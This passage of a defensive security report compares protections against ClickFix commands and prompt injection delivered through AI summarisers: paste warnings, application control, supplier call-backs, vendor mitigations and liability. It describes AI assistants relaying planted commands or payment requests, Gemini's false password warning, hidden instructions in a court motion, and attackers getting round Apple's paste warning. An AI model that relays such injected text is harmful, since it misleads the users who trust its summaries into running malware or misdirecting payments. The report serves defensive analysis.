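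Apple added a warning about pasting commands into Terminal to macOS 26.4 in March 2026. Its heading is "Possible malware, Paste blocked", according to MacRumors' *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands* (2026). Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* says the warning appears if the user doesn't regularly use Terminal and copied the command from somewhere like a website, an email app or a "chat agent". The user can still choose "Paste Anyway". If macOS recognises known malware in the command, it shows a different alert and blocks the paste, and Apple doesn't describe a way to override this block.

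Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle worked out how the feature operates and describes it in *No Paste for You!* (2026). Before allowing a paste, macOS now sends a request for approval to Apple's malware scanner. The request identifies both the program the text came from and the one it is going to, so a Mac can distinguish a command copied from a browser from one copied within Terminal. Wardle had added a similar warning to his own free tool a month earlier, but it had to watch for the keyboard shortcut. He found that other companies' security software can't use Apple's new mechanism, so those companies can't build a stricter version on top of it.

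Apple's guidance tells people not to paste a command unless they are certain what it does and where it came from. The employee probably doesn't know what the command does. She may say it came from her assistant, so it matters that Apple names chat agents among the channels scammers use. Apple doesn't say how many people paste anyway. The exemption for regular Terminal users avoids interrupting programmers, but programmers were the main targets of the shared Claude chats.

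Attackers found a way around the warning. On 8 April, 15 days after the update, Jamf, which makes security software for Apple devices, described a campaign that sent people to Script Editor, another program built into the Mac. Jamf's *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* calls the change a small adjustment with a meaningful impact. The campaign lured people with advice on freeing disk space that claimed to come from Apple, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Atomic Stealer MacOS ClickFix Attack Bypasses Apple Security Warnings*. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) considers such countermeasures important but sees them as part of a continuing back-and-forth between attackers and defenders. The switch suggests that the warning was protecting some users, since attackers would otherwise have had little reason to leave Terminal.

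Microsoft has taken a different approach on Windows. Clubic's *Windows 11* reports that Defender, the built-in antivirus program, will look for dangerous commands copied from web pages and delete them from the clipboard before anyone can paste them. Microsoft had begun the rollout, which includes home users, by its Ignite conference in November 2026 and plans to finish by the end of the year. The clipboard is a natural place to stop the threat because, as Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes it, the victim unknowingly moves the threat out of the browser and into Windows itself.

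Deleting the command doesn't rely on the employee's judgement, which is a big advantage because people seldom refuse. But Defender has to recognise the command as dangerous, so a new or unusually plain one may get through, and she could still type a short one by hand. Clubic mentions only commands copied from web pages, so it's unclear whether the protection covers one copied from a desktop assistant or an email program's summary pane. The feature is too new for anyone to have shown how well it works. Microsoft has reason to try it, since Clubic reports that ClickFix accounted for 12.8 per cent of the intrusions Defender observed in the year to June 2026, and that its volume rose 23-fold between December and May, though from a low point.

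### Limiting what a computer will run

An employer can go further by blocking the tools used to run the command. In 2025, Microsoft suggested blocking the Windows Run dialog for people who don't need it, a change most office workers would never notice. But by August 2026, Microsoft was tracking a variant called TerminalFix that directs victims to Windows Terminal or PowerShell, the system's scripting tool, instead. ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Warns Of New TerminalFix Attack Using Fake CAPTCHAs* (2026) lists Microsoft's newer advice to limit who can use PowerShell as well as the Run dialog, and to log the scripts that do run. Logs won't stop the first infection, but they would give investigators a record of the command, which DLP doesn't keep.

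Blocking programs one at a time leaves the attacker free to choose another. Application control covers more, because it lets a computer run only what the company has approved. IT Brew's *The technical controls that stop a ClickFix* reports several measures of this kind recommended by Ensar Seker, security chief at the company SOCRadar:

- A restricted mode for PowerShell can block untrusted scripts from downloading anything.
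- Microsoft's App Control for Business can reject every script that the company hasn't explicitly approved.
- A Defender rule can stop a program from running unless it is common enough, old enough or on a trusted list.
- On Macs, the company's device-management software can restrict Terminal.

IT Brew also describes a browser setting that stops websites from using the clipboard. This helps against ordinary ClickFix pages, which often copy the command to the clipboard automatically, but it wouldn't protect the employee, who copies the command from her summary on purpose.

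These controls disrupt technical staff the most. Programmers and administrators run new scripts every day, and a company's newly written software is neither widely used nor old. If the rules get in the way of their work, they will ask for exemptions, and malware on an administrator's computer can do more damage than malware on a clerk's. The company could approve scripts through a quick central process, or give technical staff a separate machine for untested code.

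Home users have a simpler version in Smart App Control, a Windows feature that blocks certain risky types of file from untrusted sources. According to text/plain's *Smart App Control* (2026), the block message offers no override, so a user who trusts the file has to remove its "from the internet" mark or temporarily switch the feature off. The feature also makes Defender's real-time monitoring less active for most processes, though not for especially interesting ones such as script engines. The file block applies to files that someone opens, so it wouldn't stop a pasted command. It might stop a file that the command downloaded, but only if that file carried the mark.

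Limits on what can run have the same effect whether the employee got the command from a summary, a shared chat, a pop-up or a caller who claimed to be from technical support, because the computer checks only the command. Ordinary ClickFix attacks are common enough to justify paying for these limits, so a company doesn't first need to know how common attacks through summaries are.

### Confirming a payment change

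No device control will stop the employee from changing a supplier's bank details, since that is her job. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and vendor changes, and Raines also considers it necessary. But approval is weak if the approver reads the same false summary. The approver needs information from outside the email, most simply from a phone call to the supplier on a number the company already had on file.

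A company that handles 30 such changes a month, at ten minutes a call, would spend five hours a month on calls, and a genuine supplier might wait a day for the new details to take effect. But the attacker would then have to deceive or impersonate someone at the supplier, or first get a false phone number into the company's records. The company should therefore confirm changes to phone numbers in the same way.

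Like application control, the call works because it tests the claim itself, so it doesn't matter whether the employee read it in a summary, the original email or a forged letter. But the call applies only to changes. Gibney's falsified invoice altered an amount and a date, which the company would catch by comparing the payment with the purchase order.

Such a rule is also less demanding for employees than general suspicion. Mynavi News notes that teaching people to doubt everything an AI system tells them would defeat the purpose of introducing it. An employee who must confirm two or three types of action can keep trusting the system's summaries for everything else.

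### What the vendors have deployed

CloudSEK and Franklin and colleagues focus on the AI system and the web around it. CloudSEK recommends cleaning the text, filtering prompts, recognising malicious commands, reducing repetition, showing where content came from, and scanning documents before internal tools read them. Franklin and colleagues add training, monitors that can suspend an agent if its behaviour changes suddenly, and standard tests. Neither list includes application control, paste warnings or confirmed payments.

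Some of the clearest changes of 2026 are on the device, where those lists help least. Apple's paste warning and Microsoft's clipboard protection both respond to ClickFix in general and don't depend on how an assistant works. Microsoft also fixed the flaw that Permiso reported in Copilot itself, at least for links.

Anthropic has come closest to following the recommendations for the model itself, with its published injection tests and its classifiers. But its separate checker in Claude Code covers the agent's proposed actions, not what the agent tells the user. OpenAI has trained models to give web content low priority, but in spring 2026 ChatGPT was still displaying unlabelled links from summarised pages. The evidence on Google is older and shows only that its 2024 mitigations didn't stop Gemini from relaying the false password warning a year later.

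The published figures mostly cover attacks that make an agent take an action. A company choosing a summariser would also want to know how often it repeats a false fix from a page, with or without attribution, but none of these vendors' figures measure that.

### Who is responsible?

Franklin and colleagues describe an "accountability gap". If a compromised agent commits a financial crime, the law doesn't yet settle how to divide liability among the agent's operator, the model provider and the website's owner. The employee's case is harder still, because the agent committed no crime. It gave her bad advice, and she used her own permissions to carry out the harmful act. An insurer or a court could reasonably ask why her employer let one person change a payment record without a check.

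The person who planted the text is the most obvious culprit, if they can be found. Search Engine Journal reports that a man suing a surgical group in Connecticut filed a motion in July 2026 containing instructions, in tiny white type, for any AI model to agree with him. He was easy to identify because the motion was his own, and the court sanctioned him. A criminal who posts a comment from a throwaway account faces no such risk.

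It makes sense to give each preventive task to whoever can do it. Only the summariser's developer can decide what text reaches the model and how the answer shows its sources. The employer controls the computers and the payment process. The employee is least able to detect the attack, and as Raines says, people have learned to distrust emails but not their own AI assistants.

Bug-bounty programmes, through which companies invite reports of security flaws and often pay for them, affect whether developers do their part. The handling of the known cases doesn't settle whether a misleading summary counts as a flaw in its own right:

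- Microsoft accepted the Copilot report, but classed the flaw as information disclosure, and the attack could leak private messages.
- OpenAI's labels for the ChatGPhish report are ambiguous. Only "Not Applicable" hints that the problem was out of scope, and the later "Duplicate" undercuts that reading, though Lenta.ru says there were serious differences from the earlier report.
- 0din accepted Gemini's false password warning, which leaked no data. But 0din collects reports about AI systems in general, so its decision doesn't show how Google's own programme would have ruled.

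Microsoft accepted the Copilot flaw as a vulnerability, so customers can look up its severity rating and the date of the fix in a public record. If a programme rejects reports of deception that leaks no data, researchers have less reason to look for it and customers have no record to consult. A programme could accept such reports without accepting every wrong answer if it required researchers to reproduce the false statement and show that an outsider's text caused it.

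### The defences compared

The table rates each defence against a hidden command, a command in plain view and a payment request in plain language. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, not measured success rates.

| Defence | Hidden command | Visible command | Plain-language payment request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on only visible text | Strong, until attackers find a new hiding place | None | Strong if the request is hidden, otherwise none |
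| Removing duplicates | Weak, because one copy remains | None | Weak if hidden, otherwise none |
| Training the model to report instructions | Partial | Partial, if the summary keeps the attribution | Partial, because genuine notices look the same |
| Checking exact items against the visible page | Strong | None, because the command is on the page | Weak, unless the summary includes an account number |
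| Quoting the source and naming its author | Partial, because no visible passage supports the command | Partial, because the reader must judge the author | Partial, for the same reason |
| Disabling live links and pictures | None | None | None, unless the request relies on a link |
| Warning about or deleting pasted commands | Partial | Partial | None |
| Application control and script limits | Strong, except where staff have exemptions | Strong, with the same exception | None |
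| Calling the supplier on a known number | None | None | Strong |
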